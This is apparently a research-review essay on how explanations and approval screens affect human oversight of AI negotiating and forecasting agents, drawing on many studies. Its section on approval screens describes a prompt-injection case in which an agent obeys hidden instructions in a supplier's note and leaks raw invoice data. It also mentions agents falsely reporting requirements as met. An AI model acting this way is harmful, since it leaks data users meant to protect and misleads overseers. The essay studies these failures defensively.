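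The nine people who reasoned back and forth did very well, but this is weak evidence that their method works. Ming didn't assign the styles, and those nine also scored much higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, so they may have done well anyway. The nine who checked their own guesses did worse than if they had always answered 50%. According to Ming, they used the model to confirm what they already thought. A buyer who asks the agent whether 900 units sounds reasonable risks the same mistake.

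A separate group used a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. More of them reasoned back and forth (30% versus 21%), but those inclined to adopt an answer scored only 14.9, about the same as people without a model. Users disliked the questioning model, rating it 1 to 2 on a 10-point scale.

Written arguments can also shift people's estimates in the wrong direction. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions. A language model's argument for an answer raised their ratings of implausible wrong answers and lowered their ratings of right answers that had already seemed highly plausible. An argument that a port strike is coming might similarly raise the estimate of a buyer who had rightly considered it unlikely, though the study didn't test forecasts.

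A person can improve the software's forecast even if they are less accurate than the software. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a language model system and compares its forecasts with prices on betting markets. On one set of questions, the system was more accurate than the market, and taking the market price into account didn't help. On a harder set, the market was more accurate, but the best combination still gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. The system improved the combined forecast because it added something that the market price didn't reflect.

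### When people know something the model doesn't

Most of these experiments left out the approver's main advantage, which is information that the software lacks. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) is an exception. In its experiment, 130 students in Sydney forecast a product's sales for 41 months, starting from statistical forecasts that ignored promotions. In nine months, a message announced a promotion and gave the estimated effects of similar past promotions. In another seven, the message contained rumours or managers' hunches.

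One group worked without help. A second group received guidance with a short reason. If people in this group were about to leave a forecast unchanged in a promotion month, the software told them the forecast couldn't include the extra sales. If they were about to change a forecast in any other month, it warned them that there was no promotion and that a change would probably reduce accuracy. For a third group, the software blocked small changes. The table shows the average error as a percentage of demand, leaving out random variation.

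| Type of month | Forecast left unchanged | No help | Guidance | Small changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (25) | 19.6% | 22.9% | 22.8% | 24.7% |
| Rumour (7) | 22.4% | 26.3% | 25.4% | 33.5% |
| Promotion (9) | 30.2% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 28.9% |
| All (41) | 22.4% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% |

People without help greatly improved the promotion forecasts but made all the others worse, so overall they did slightly worse than the software. If they had changed only the promotion forecasts, the average error would have been about 20.8%, lower than any figure in the bottom row. Field studies of overrides have also found that large adjustments, which usually reflect a known event, help more often than small ones.

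The guidance was correct, but people often ignored it. They made more than 77% of the changes it advised against and only 48% of the changes it suggested. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may have resented a challenge to a decision they had already made, or that a terse message was less persuasive than a colourful rumour. Blocking small changes backfired, because people often made larger ones instead.

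*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm that lacked some of their information. Their tendency to average their own forecast with the algorithm's was another mistake, and it increased the error by 20% to 61%.

Averaging gives too little weight to what the person knows, though it seems sensible. Suppose the buyer ignores the agent at first and estimates from memory that a month with the promotion would bring sales of 1,160, which is 60 too high. Subtracting 220 for the cancellation gives 940, and averaging this with the agent's 1,100 gives 1,020. That average keeps half of the buyer's error and includes only half of the cancellation's effect. The buyer should start from the agent's forecast and subtract the 220 units it wrongly includes, which gives 880. A commitment of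 1,000 units still looks safe with a forecast of 1,020, but clearly not with one of 880.

To make this correction, the buyer has to know whether the agent counted the promotion. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even when they could not see how the algorithm worked. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced the error by 34%.

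This is the best evidence in these studies that an explanation can make final forecasts more accurate when the approver has information the model lacks. The explanation that worked only listed the inputs, without explaining how the algorithm combined them. For the buyer, a line such as "Includes the spring promotion, from the marketing calendar of 3 March" might be enough. None of these experiments tested whether such a line still works when a language model adds a persuasive paragraph defending the 1,100 units.

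## Do people make better deals when the agent advises and explains?

Events can show that a forecast was wrong, but a buyer doesn't find out whether the supplier would have accepted a lower price. To judge deals, researchers therefore usually assign each participant a payoff for every possible outcome and compare the result with the best one available. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Choose Your Agent* with 243 people who could get different kinds of help from the same agent.

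### A trading game with three kinds of help

The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values, between 10 cents and $1, for the other colours. Players take turns proposing a swap, and the other two each accept or decline. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, each player is paid their surplus, the value their chips have gained since the start.

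Suppose a player who values blue chips at 20 cents swaps five of them for five green chips with a player who values blue at 90 cents. The first player gains $1.50 and the second gains $2.00. If they had swapped one chip for one, their combined gain would have been only 70 cents. Each player can make only three proposals, so small swaps waste much of the possible gain.

Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total surplus a group could reach if everyone knew all the values and nobody ended up worse off. A group's score is the share of this maximum it achieves. Groups of people without AI averaged 0.537. When Zhu and colleagues simulated games in which their agent played all three seats, it scored 0.595. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had instructions to avoid very small trades.

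Each group played three games in random order, with a different form of help in each. An advisor recommended a move and gave a rationale, and the player could submit, change or ignore it. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its rationale but couldn't stop the move. On every turn, players chose whether to use the help.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
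|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Share of proposals made with its help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in group score compared with people alone | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offers made with AI | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offers made without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

Only the delegate clearly raised the group score, to about 16% above what people achieved alone. This increase was significant before correcting for the three comparisons (p = 0.033) but not after (p = 0.10), although the paper's abstract calls it significant.

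The comparison with people alone is also less reliable than it looks, because those groups played in the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues say the pay was identical, with a base of $10, but Qian and colleagues report a base of $4. The 72 earlier groups also seem to have played games with two, three and four colours, which differ in difficulty.

Players who preferred the advisor often said it helped them play well, and many liked staying in control. The researchers deliberately didn't mention in the instructions that the agent outperformed people, so it was reasonable for players to want to keep control.

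### Where the extra surplus came from

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that people weaken good proposals before the other players see them. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and made it smaller more often than larger. Only 31% changed their own draft offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck with their first answer 96% of the time.

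However, the filter explains little of the gap between the advisor and the delegate. Accepted offers made with AI created about $506 in the advisor games, even after people had edited them, and $526 in the delegate games. Offers made without AI created about $420 in the advisor games and $578 in the delegate games. Nearly nine tenths of the gap therefore came from offers people made on their own.

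Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved trading for everyone, but the advisor introduced about as many good offers without that effect. They also acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have preferred to play by hand when the only help was a delegate they couldn't overrule. In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate for proposals gained slightly more than those who did, so there is little evidence that delegating helped the person who delegated.

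Time pressure may also have made the advisor and coach look worse. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the agent took more than ten of those seconds to answer. Drafting an offer, waiting for the coach and revising the draft took 35 to 40 seconds. A buyer who has several hours to consider a contract might make better use of the same advice.

The other players also didn't know who was using AI, which may have made the delegate's results look better than they would if people knew. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided points in groups of three, where any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. All the players were human, but the software presented some to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less per round. The gap was almost as large when the instructions described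 the AI as acting for a person. A delegate that openly identifies itself as AI might therefore get worse terms, although people may be less harsh in a trade where both sides gain.

### What the game can't show about explanations

The delegate and the advisor both gave rationales, so explanation can't account for the difference between them. The difference comes from who made the final move, together with the time pressure. To measure the effect of the rationales, Zhu and colleagues would have needed an advisor that recommended moves without reasons. They would also have needed a delegate whose moves the player could cancel, to separate the effect of a veto from that of having to submit every move.

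They didn't test how good the agent's explanations were either. The agent's instructions contained two sample explanations to imitate, and one describes a swap for blue chips when the offer it explains is to buy red ones. If the agent made similar mistakes during the games, players had good reason to ignore some of its explanations.

The biggest limitation for approvers is that the experimenters fixed everyone's goals. The agent received the player's exact chip values, and the player had no other stake in the result, so the player could improve on an offer only by bargaining better than the agent. A player who proposed an even swap because it seemed fair lost points, even though fairness might be worth something to a firm that will need the same supplier again next year.

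The invented buyer shows how such scoring can mislead. The agent proposes $10.80 and a commitment of 1,000 units, but the promotion is off and the forecast has dropped to 880. Suppose the buyer changes the offer to $11.20 and 800 units, still with 60 days to pay. The deal's score under the agent's utility function would fall from 0.56 to 0.54. The higher price would add roughly $370 to the firm's costs, but the firm would avoid about 108 unsold units that would have cost it nearly $1,200. An experiment that measured deals by the agent's utility function would count the buyer's change as making the deal worse.

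### Students who judged explained negotiators

The other experiments did vary the explanation, but they measured opinions instead of deals. In the AITA studies by Zahedi and colleagues, students imagined themselves in roles such as a sous-chef sharing kitchen work with a chef. Those who preferred a different division of the tasks judged the explanations.

In the kitchen scenario, the simulated negotiation and a full list of everyone's costs both scored 4.0 out of 5 for being convincing, while a bare assertion that others would object scored 2.3. In a class project with more tasks, the three explanations scored 4.4, 3.4 and 2.8 respectively. In that project, the simulated negotiation was the hardest to understand. In the second study, students saw only the simulated negotiation and found it understandable and moderately convincing.

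Nobody did any of the work, and the studies didn't measure whether the explanation led students to accept a division of it that they had rejected. AITA's explanations are also designed to refute the student's objection, which is harmful if the student objects because of a bad back that AITA doesn't know about. Zahedi and colleagues mention in a footnote that an objection could start a conversation about preferences nobody had specified, but they leave this for later work.

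In 2023, several bachelor students at Delft University of Technology tested descriptions of a negotiating agent's strategy. Participants used the Pocket Negotiator to negotiate with a computer opponent over who would do which pizza-making tasks and how much each would eat. The agent suggested bids, which participants could use or replace. Afterwards, participants answered eight questions about their trust in the agent, which gave a total score between 8 and 40.

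Germanov (2023), in *How truthful explanation of a conceder negotiation agent affects human trust*, tested an agent that made concessions over time. The 15 people who read a truthful description of this strategy had an average trust score of 24.9, compared with 22.5 for the 15 who read a neutral one (p = 0.26). van der Werff (2023), in *Negotiating task allocation in a team*, made the same comparison with an agent that conceded very little. Both groups of 15 averaged 26.5. Some participants asked what the agent had done, probably because its suggested bids were nearly identical.

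These results are very weak evidence that describing the strategy makes no difference. With 15 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Germanov found a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which would take roughly 90 people per group to detect reliably. A fellow student supplied the data for Germanov's neutral group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The neutral description also wasn't entirely neutral, since it described the agent as seeking the best overall result for both parties.

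A third thesis, *The Effect of Different Explanations of Conceder Negotiation Style on the Trust* (Hasdemir, 2023), compared a truthful description of a conceding agent with one that described the opposite strategy. Hasdemir concluded that people tend to trust an agent less when it doesn't behave as described. This finding is also about trust, and none of the three theses reports whether a truthful description led people to choose better bids. Such a description could have helped them do so, because a person who knows that the agent keeps conceding could stop following its suggestions once they become too generous.

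### Does a person's veto destroy value?

This evidence could mean that human review makes deals worse and that explanations should therefore persuade people to leave good proposals alone. The strongest support is that people rejected or ignored advice from an agent that played better than they did. Principals may also be poor judges of the deals they get. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that in Anthropic's trading pilots, better models got better prices but users didn't notice the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues' review also supports this interpretation, because it found that when an AI was better at a task than people were, people working with it did worse than the AI alone.

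Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest showing users the agent's track record and letting it act unless the user cancels within a short period. They still want people to have a role, and they acknowledge that the small, even swaps people favour may build trust that a nine-turn game can't reward.

The opposing view is that real principals have goals they haven't told the agent, so a veto helps them in a way that games with assigned payoffs can't show. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* provides some evidence that such goals are common. In its experiment, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. After some pairs reached a deal, a language model interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted.

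Both sides accepted the revised deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The revised deals added terms that most pairs had left out, such as a closing date or help with transferring the domain, and almost never changed the price. People who went through this process rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who kept their first deal. Some of this difference may reflect the attention people received from being interviewed, because the comparison group had no interview.

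The paper also describes older software that suggested improved deals based on preferences people had stated before negotiating. Of the 14 pairs who had an inefficient deal and reached the suggestion stage, only three improved it. Participants reported that their preferences had changed during the negotiation, so the suggestions no longer appealed to them. An agent using a month-old utility function could easily have the same problem.

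This evidence supports asking people what they want more than it supports giving them a veto. In the domain experiment, the interviews uncovered the missing goals, and few people refused the result. Similarly, in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, simulated users raised payouts by taking part actively but not by only consenting to the deal. If the buyer could tell the agent about the cancelled promotion before it made an offer, they would have less need to reject the offer.

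A veto is still useful when a proposal reminds the buyer of something they left out of the briefing. Few buyers would think to mention warehouse space, but a commitment of 1,200 units might remind them of it. The veto is also the only protection if the agent ignores what the buyer said. But people can invent a hidden goal to justify any refusal. Planners, for example, say they adjust forecasts because of special knowledge, yet many of their adjustments don't help.

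### An experiment that would decide between them

The two views make different predictions once people have goals that the agent doesn't know about. Researchers could adapt the chip game to test this:

1. Give each participant private chip values and pass these on to the agent.
2. Then tell half of the participants about an extra goal, such as a $3 penalty for finishing with more than 12 red chips. Don't tell the agent.
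3. Randomly let the agent act alone, let the participant refuse or change its offers, or let the participant only update its instructions.
4. Randomly show no explanation, a paragraph arguing for the offer, or a list of the goals and facts the agent used.
5. Stop the clock while the agent is working, and score every participant on the full payoff, including any penalty.

If review mainly destroys value, participants with a veto should earn less than those whose agent acts alone, even when they face the penalty, and the persuasive paragraph should raise earnings. If unstated goals matter more, the veto should reduce earnings without the penalty and increase them with it. The list should also lower the unsafe approval rate without lowering the legitimate approval rate much, because participants could see that the red chips were missing from the agent's goals. If updating the instructions worked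 as well as a veto, firms could ask approvers for new information before each round instead of asking for their approval afterward.

The experiment would need about 2,700 people, even before varying the explanations, to reliably detect that the penalty changes the effect of a veto by 0.08. That is about 225 groups of three in each of four conditions, assuming group scores vary as much as in Zhu and colleagues' study, where the standard deviation was about 0.21. The study by Godazgar and colleagues was not much smaller, with 2,234 people.

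Even then, the result would depend on the size of the penalty, since a large enough penalty would always justify a veto. The game could only show how important an unstated goal must be before a veto does more good than harm. To find out whether real goals are that important, a firm could have its agent negotiate a set of similar purchases and randomly choose which ones a buyer reviews. Colleagues who know the firm's needs but took no part would then compare the deals without knowing which ones the buyer had reviewed. If they usually preferred the unreviewed deals, the case for explanations that encourage acceptance would be much stronger.

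## What should an approval screen show?

A buyer will veto only an offer that looks wrong, and whether an offer of 1,000 units looks wrong depends on what the software shows. Several experiments published in 2026 varied what people saw before they approved an agent's work. The agents mostly wrote emails and code, made purchases and found answers on the web, so the results apply only partly to supply contracts.

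### Four screens for the same requests

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note with hidden instructions and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. The user can tell that the request breaks their original instructions only if they know what went into the file several steps earlier.

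Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a screen for such cases, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). Separate software records what the agent does and traces which data went into which file, so the screen doesn't depend on the agent's own account, which may be false. The screen shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact action awaiting approval, and a sentence or two on the combined consequence of that action and the earlier ones. In the example, the user reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user has to judge whether that breaks the instruction, and can open the logged events behind the statement.

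Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three simpler ones. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each participant decided on 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement, for 960 decisions in all. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median decision time |
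|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell from 66 to 29 out of 120 between the first screen and the last, a drop too large to put down to chance. The effects of the individual steps are less certain. Going from the log to the Ledger lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster with the Ledger. The study is therefore good evidence for showing approvers the relevant facts, but only tentative evidence that organising them around a consequence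 helps further.

The third screen added both the instruction and the log, so nobody can tell which one helped. Hossain and colleagues also didn't preregister their analyses (publicly commit to them before seeing the data).

The Ledger made no difference to how often people approved requests that were harmful only because of a chain of several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the Ledger. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short for such chains and suggest drawing them instead.

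A stated consequence can also be wrong. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other six. It wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions. When the software could observe only part of the agent's activity, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. Nobody has tested whether people notice when the statement on the screen is wrong.

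The same software can block actions without asking anyone. In tests with one small language model as the agent, blocking every action the software flagged or couldn't assess cut the runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120. Completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. A firm should therefore let software enforce whatever it can check and leave the rest to the approver.

### When the richer screen is worth it

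The formula for the net value of a review can compare the first screen with the last. The Ledger catches 37 more bad requests out of 120 and wrongly refuses 7 more good ones out of 120. Leaving reading time aside, it is the better screen if

q × (37/120) × L > (1 − q) × (7/120) × G

where, as before, q is the share of bad proposals, L the loss avoided by catching one, and G the loss from refusing a good one. Rearranging gives

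L/G > (7/37) × (1 − q)/q

| Share of proposals that are bad | The Ledger pays if a bad approval costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 0.2 times a wrong refusal |
| 10% | 1.7 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times |
| 1% | 19 times |

In the earlier invented example, a bad approval cost $2,000 and a wrong refusal cost $500, a ratio of four. At that ratio, the Ledger would save money only if more than about 4.5% of proposals were bad.

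Reading time changes this very little. If an approver's time costs $60 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost 28 cents per proposal. The firm pays this for every proposal but benefits only from the few extra catches, so each one has to avoid about $18 more in losses if 5% of proposals are bad, and about $91 more if 1% are.

The number seven in the formula is very uncertain. Even if all the decisions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the change in legitimate approvals would run from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 14. If the fall were 14 points and 5% of proposals were bad, the required ratio would be about 8.5 instead of 3.6. If legitimate approvals didn't fall at all, the Ledger would only have to be useful enough to justify the reading time.

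The calculation also assumes that approvers stay equally alert when bad proposals are rare. Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, and the effort account predicts that approvers will be less alert when fewer are. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rates changed by at least 5 percentage points over time, 65% came to approve more. If habit halved the number of extra bad proposals that approvers catch, the required ratios would double.

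### A sensible process can still produce a wrong result

Many agents list the steps they took, which an approver can check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and displays its actions with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

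In the first, participants gave the agent tasks such as working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers to the aquarium question were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study tested three ways of summarising finished work. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw a written summary with links to sources, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. The buyer could make the same mistake if the marketing calendar is out of date, because reading the sales records, consulting the calendar and then calculating a forecast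 would still look like a sensible process.

Those percentages are only suggestive. Each type of summary came with different questions, some of which may have been harder, and people took longest with the checklist.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the requirements, the assumptions and links to the evidence in a new interface, and compared it with the agent's usual display. The average time to recognise a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds, though that could be chance in such a small study. Participants didn't recognise more wrong answers with the new interface, and the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 with either display. They were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with the new interface (4.8 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.6). It put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent reported as met, even if the report was false,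 and the researchers think the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

Asking people to identify assumptions themselves has produced equally mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, another had to imagine a key step failing, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but only its difference from the group that imagined a failure was significant. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group that did neither exercise. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the assumption exercise was the most effective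 at reducing overreliance.

### Checks that can't reveal the fault

Approvers may also check a proposal and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described accepting plausible output without evaluating it properly. Some realised this only after something had visibly failed.

They then observed 36 programmers working with a coding agent. Each programmer had six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't detect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

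Programmers went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so carelessness doesn't explain most of these failures. But in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. One program, for instance, ignored refunds when totalling a customer's charges. The supplied example couldn't reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Programmers produced evidence that could reveal the mistake in 35 cases, and recognised what it meant in 30 of those.

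Confirming that $10.80 is below the $11.00 limit is a generic check of this kind. It is correct and reassuring, but unrelated to the cancelled promotion. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems make clear what a passed check establishes and highlight what remains untested. They haven't tried this, but their suggestion is a good argument for asking the buyer directly whether the promotion is still on.

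### Rules that users write in advance

A firm could need fewer approvals if the buyer set rules beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. The assigned task required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

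One group decided on every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user. The third group set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with the model. After adjustment, the gap between writing rules and deciding on every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between writing rules and using the model was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

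Participants in this group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the rules decided nothing in advance. When the assistant asked about unrequested actions, participants approved two thirds of them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

Some unrequested actions are welcome. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which few firms would object to. Even excluding that call, the rule writers approved 61% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 32% in the group that decided on everything. Yan's data aren't enough to determine why the groups differed. Some of the rule writers joined after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar among the earlier participants alone.

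This is a reason for the buyer's firm to write limits that refuse rather than ask the buyer wherever it already knows the answer, as it does for the price. Asking makes more sense for the commitment, because the right answer may depend on something only the buyer knows, but then the question needs to be good.

### A screen for the buyer

Suppose the firm told the agent, "Pay no more than $11.00 with 60 days' credit. Don't commit to more than we expect to sell." The approval screen could look like this. The last column, which the buyer wouldn't see, rates the evidence for including each item.

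| Item | What the buyer reads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's limits | "Pay no more than $11.00 with 60 days' credit. Don't commit to more than we expect to sell." | Tested only together with a log |
| The exact offer | $10.80 a unit, payment in 60 days, commitment of 1,000 units. The supplier receives this offer as soon as you approve. | Tested, effect uncertain |
| The consequence | We expect to sell 1,100 units. There is a 30% chance of unsold stock, and the average surplus is 38 units. | Tested, effect uncertain |
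| The assumption that matters most | **Is the spring promotion still on?** Without it we expect to sell 880 units, the chance of unsold stock is 73%, and the average surplus is 152 units. | Mixed |
| The best alternative with the same credit | $11.13 a unit, commitment of 800 units. It costs about the same if the promotion goes ahead and about $860 less if it doesn't. The supplier hasn't seen this offer. | **Argument alone** |
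| Links to the evidence | Marketing calendar of 3 March; sales records; all offers so far | Possibly faster, not more accurate |

The buyer heard this morning that marketing had cancelled the promotion, and can now see that expected sales are 880 and that committing to 1,000 breaks the second instruction. As with the auditor's file, the offer looks permissible until the approver connects it with an earlier event.

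If the screen quotes **the firm's limits**, the buyer doesn't have to remember them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, unsafe approvals fell from 43.3% to 32.5% when the screen also showed the instruction and the log, but the log alone may account for the whole drop.

Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% when the screen showed **the exact offer**, though that difference alone could be due to chance. The software should take the terms from the log, as it should for any approval request, and ask for approval again if any of them later changes. Hossain and colleagues designed their software this way.

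**The consequence**, stated in unsold units, has the support of the uncertain fall from 32.5% to 24.2%.

The forecasting experiment described earlier supports showing **the assumption** more strongly than the studies of assumption lists do. In that experiment, telling people what information an algorithm had used cut their errors by 25%. Like the buyer, those people knew things the algorithm didn't. In the Ledger experiment, the log already contained the facts that showed a request was bad. But nobody has logged the cancellation, so the most the screen can do is prompt the buyer to remember it.

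The software can rerun the forecast without each planned event or large customer in turn, and display the one whose absence most increases the chance of unsold stock. This lets it choose the right assumption without data about the cancellation.

No experiment described here tested whether showing **the best alternative** improves approvals. Some participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked to see other options, but people also ask for explanations that don't help them. The reason to show it is that the buyer can't tell whether a 73% chance of unsold stock is acceptable without knowing how much it would cost to avoid. The $860 figure is based on the assumptions that unsold units are worthless and that the firm can buy any units beyond its commitment at the contract price.

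**The links** let the buyer confirm that the promotion came from a calendar dated 3 March. They were part of the interface that seemed to make people faster at finding errors but not more accurate. The reason to keep them is that the buyer would otherwise have to take the other items on trust.

Nobody has tested the six items together, and each one makes the others easier to overlook. In the Ledger experiment, people rated their workload at 27 out of 100 with the plain prompt and 43 with the Ledger. The screen should therefore leave out the utility score of 0.56 and the explanation of how the agent reached its offer. Both can go behind a link, with the agent's reasons labelled as unverified. The screen should also omit green ticks for limits the software has already enforced, since they could make an outdated forecast look approved.

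### More than yes or no

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews how current agents ask for permission. The simplest systems only let the user allow or deny an action, while others accept comments or changes, as the coding agent Devin does in its plan reviews.

The buyer needs a third button next to the assumption, labelled "No, the promotion is off". Pressing it would lower the forecast to 880, the software would detect that the offer now breaks the firm's limit, and the agent would draft a new one. Unlike a plain refusal, this would give the agent the missing fact. Refusing a good offer by mistake should also do less harm, because the negotiation continues. The case for this button is based only on reasoning, although several people in the first Magentic-UI study said they wanted to propose an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting.

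The screen could also require approvers to give a reason for each decision. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, asked 129 students to accept or reject eight AI suggestions for improving their essays, and required a randomly chosen group to write a brief reason for each decision. Four suggestions were deliberately flawed, for example because they cited invented research. Requiring a reason cut acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of sound ones was 86% with the requirement and 81% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

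This result is clearer than any difference between neighbouring screens in the Ledger experiment. But students who didn't simply accept everything took a median of 297 seconds with the requirement and 121 without it, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. Many reasons were also empty, such as "worth adding", and some students gave the same reason for every flawed suggestion. A buyer with forty offers a day would probably soon do the same. The firm could reserve the requirement for large commitments and ask something specific, such as "Why do you expect to sell 1,000 units?"

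### How often to ask

If the screen appears too often, people stop reading it or switch it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. Prompts that showed a technical command instead of its effect were a problem in 31 reports.

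In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight people were dissatisfied with agents that asked for confirmation only when the whole task was finished. But one of them would rather do the work themselves than check every step.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) examines when a shopping agent should buy something without asking. That depends on how strong the agent's evidence is that the user wants the purchase, whether the purchase is reversible, what it costs, and how urgent it is. People also differ about which purchases an agent should make without asking, and a few of a person's past decisions predicted their preferences better than any choice of model or instructions that the paper tested. The buyer's firm could similarly have each buyer mark which of a few dozen old offers were worth reviewing.

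Planting an occasional faulty offer might keep buyers alert, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came directly after a visible failure. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, so the true drop may be much smaller.

Which offers get the full screen should also depend on the cost of a wrong refusal. Catching the mistake in the buyer's offer would save about $860 if the supplier accepts the alternative. With the approval rates from the Ledger experiment and the same cost of reading time, the full screen is better than a plain prompt if a wrong refusal costs less than about $230 when 5% of offers are bad. When 1% are bad, the limit is about $40. A refusal that only makes the agent redraft the offer may well cost less than that. If the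 supplier is likely to walk away, the full screen is worthwhile only when bad offers are common or very expensive.

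## Is there evidence from real deployments that explanations improve oversight?

To learn whether explanations help approvers at work, a firm would have to randomly assign approvers to review real offers and forecasts with or without them. It would count the bad proposals each group caught and the good ones each group refused. Later it would compare the groups on prices paid, unsold stock, or forecast errors.

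None of the deployments described below compared oversight with and without explanations, though some firms may have done so without publishing the results. The closest evidence is about how many deals agents close, whether people notice when their agent bargained badly, what happens when managers overrule software, and how often users click "approve".

### Supplier negotiations

Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for tail spend, the many small contracts that nobody has time to negotiate individually. In an early trial in Canada with 89 suppliers, the agent reached a deal with 64% of them and saved 1.5% on average, according to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022). DeWitt was a Walmart executive, so these are company figures.

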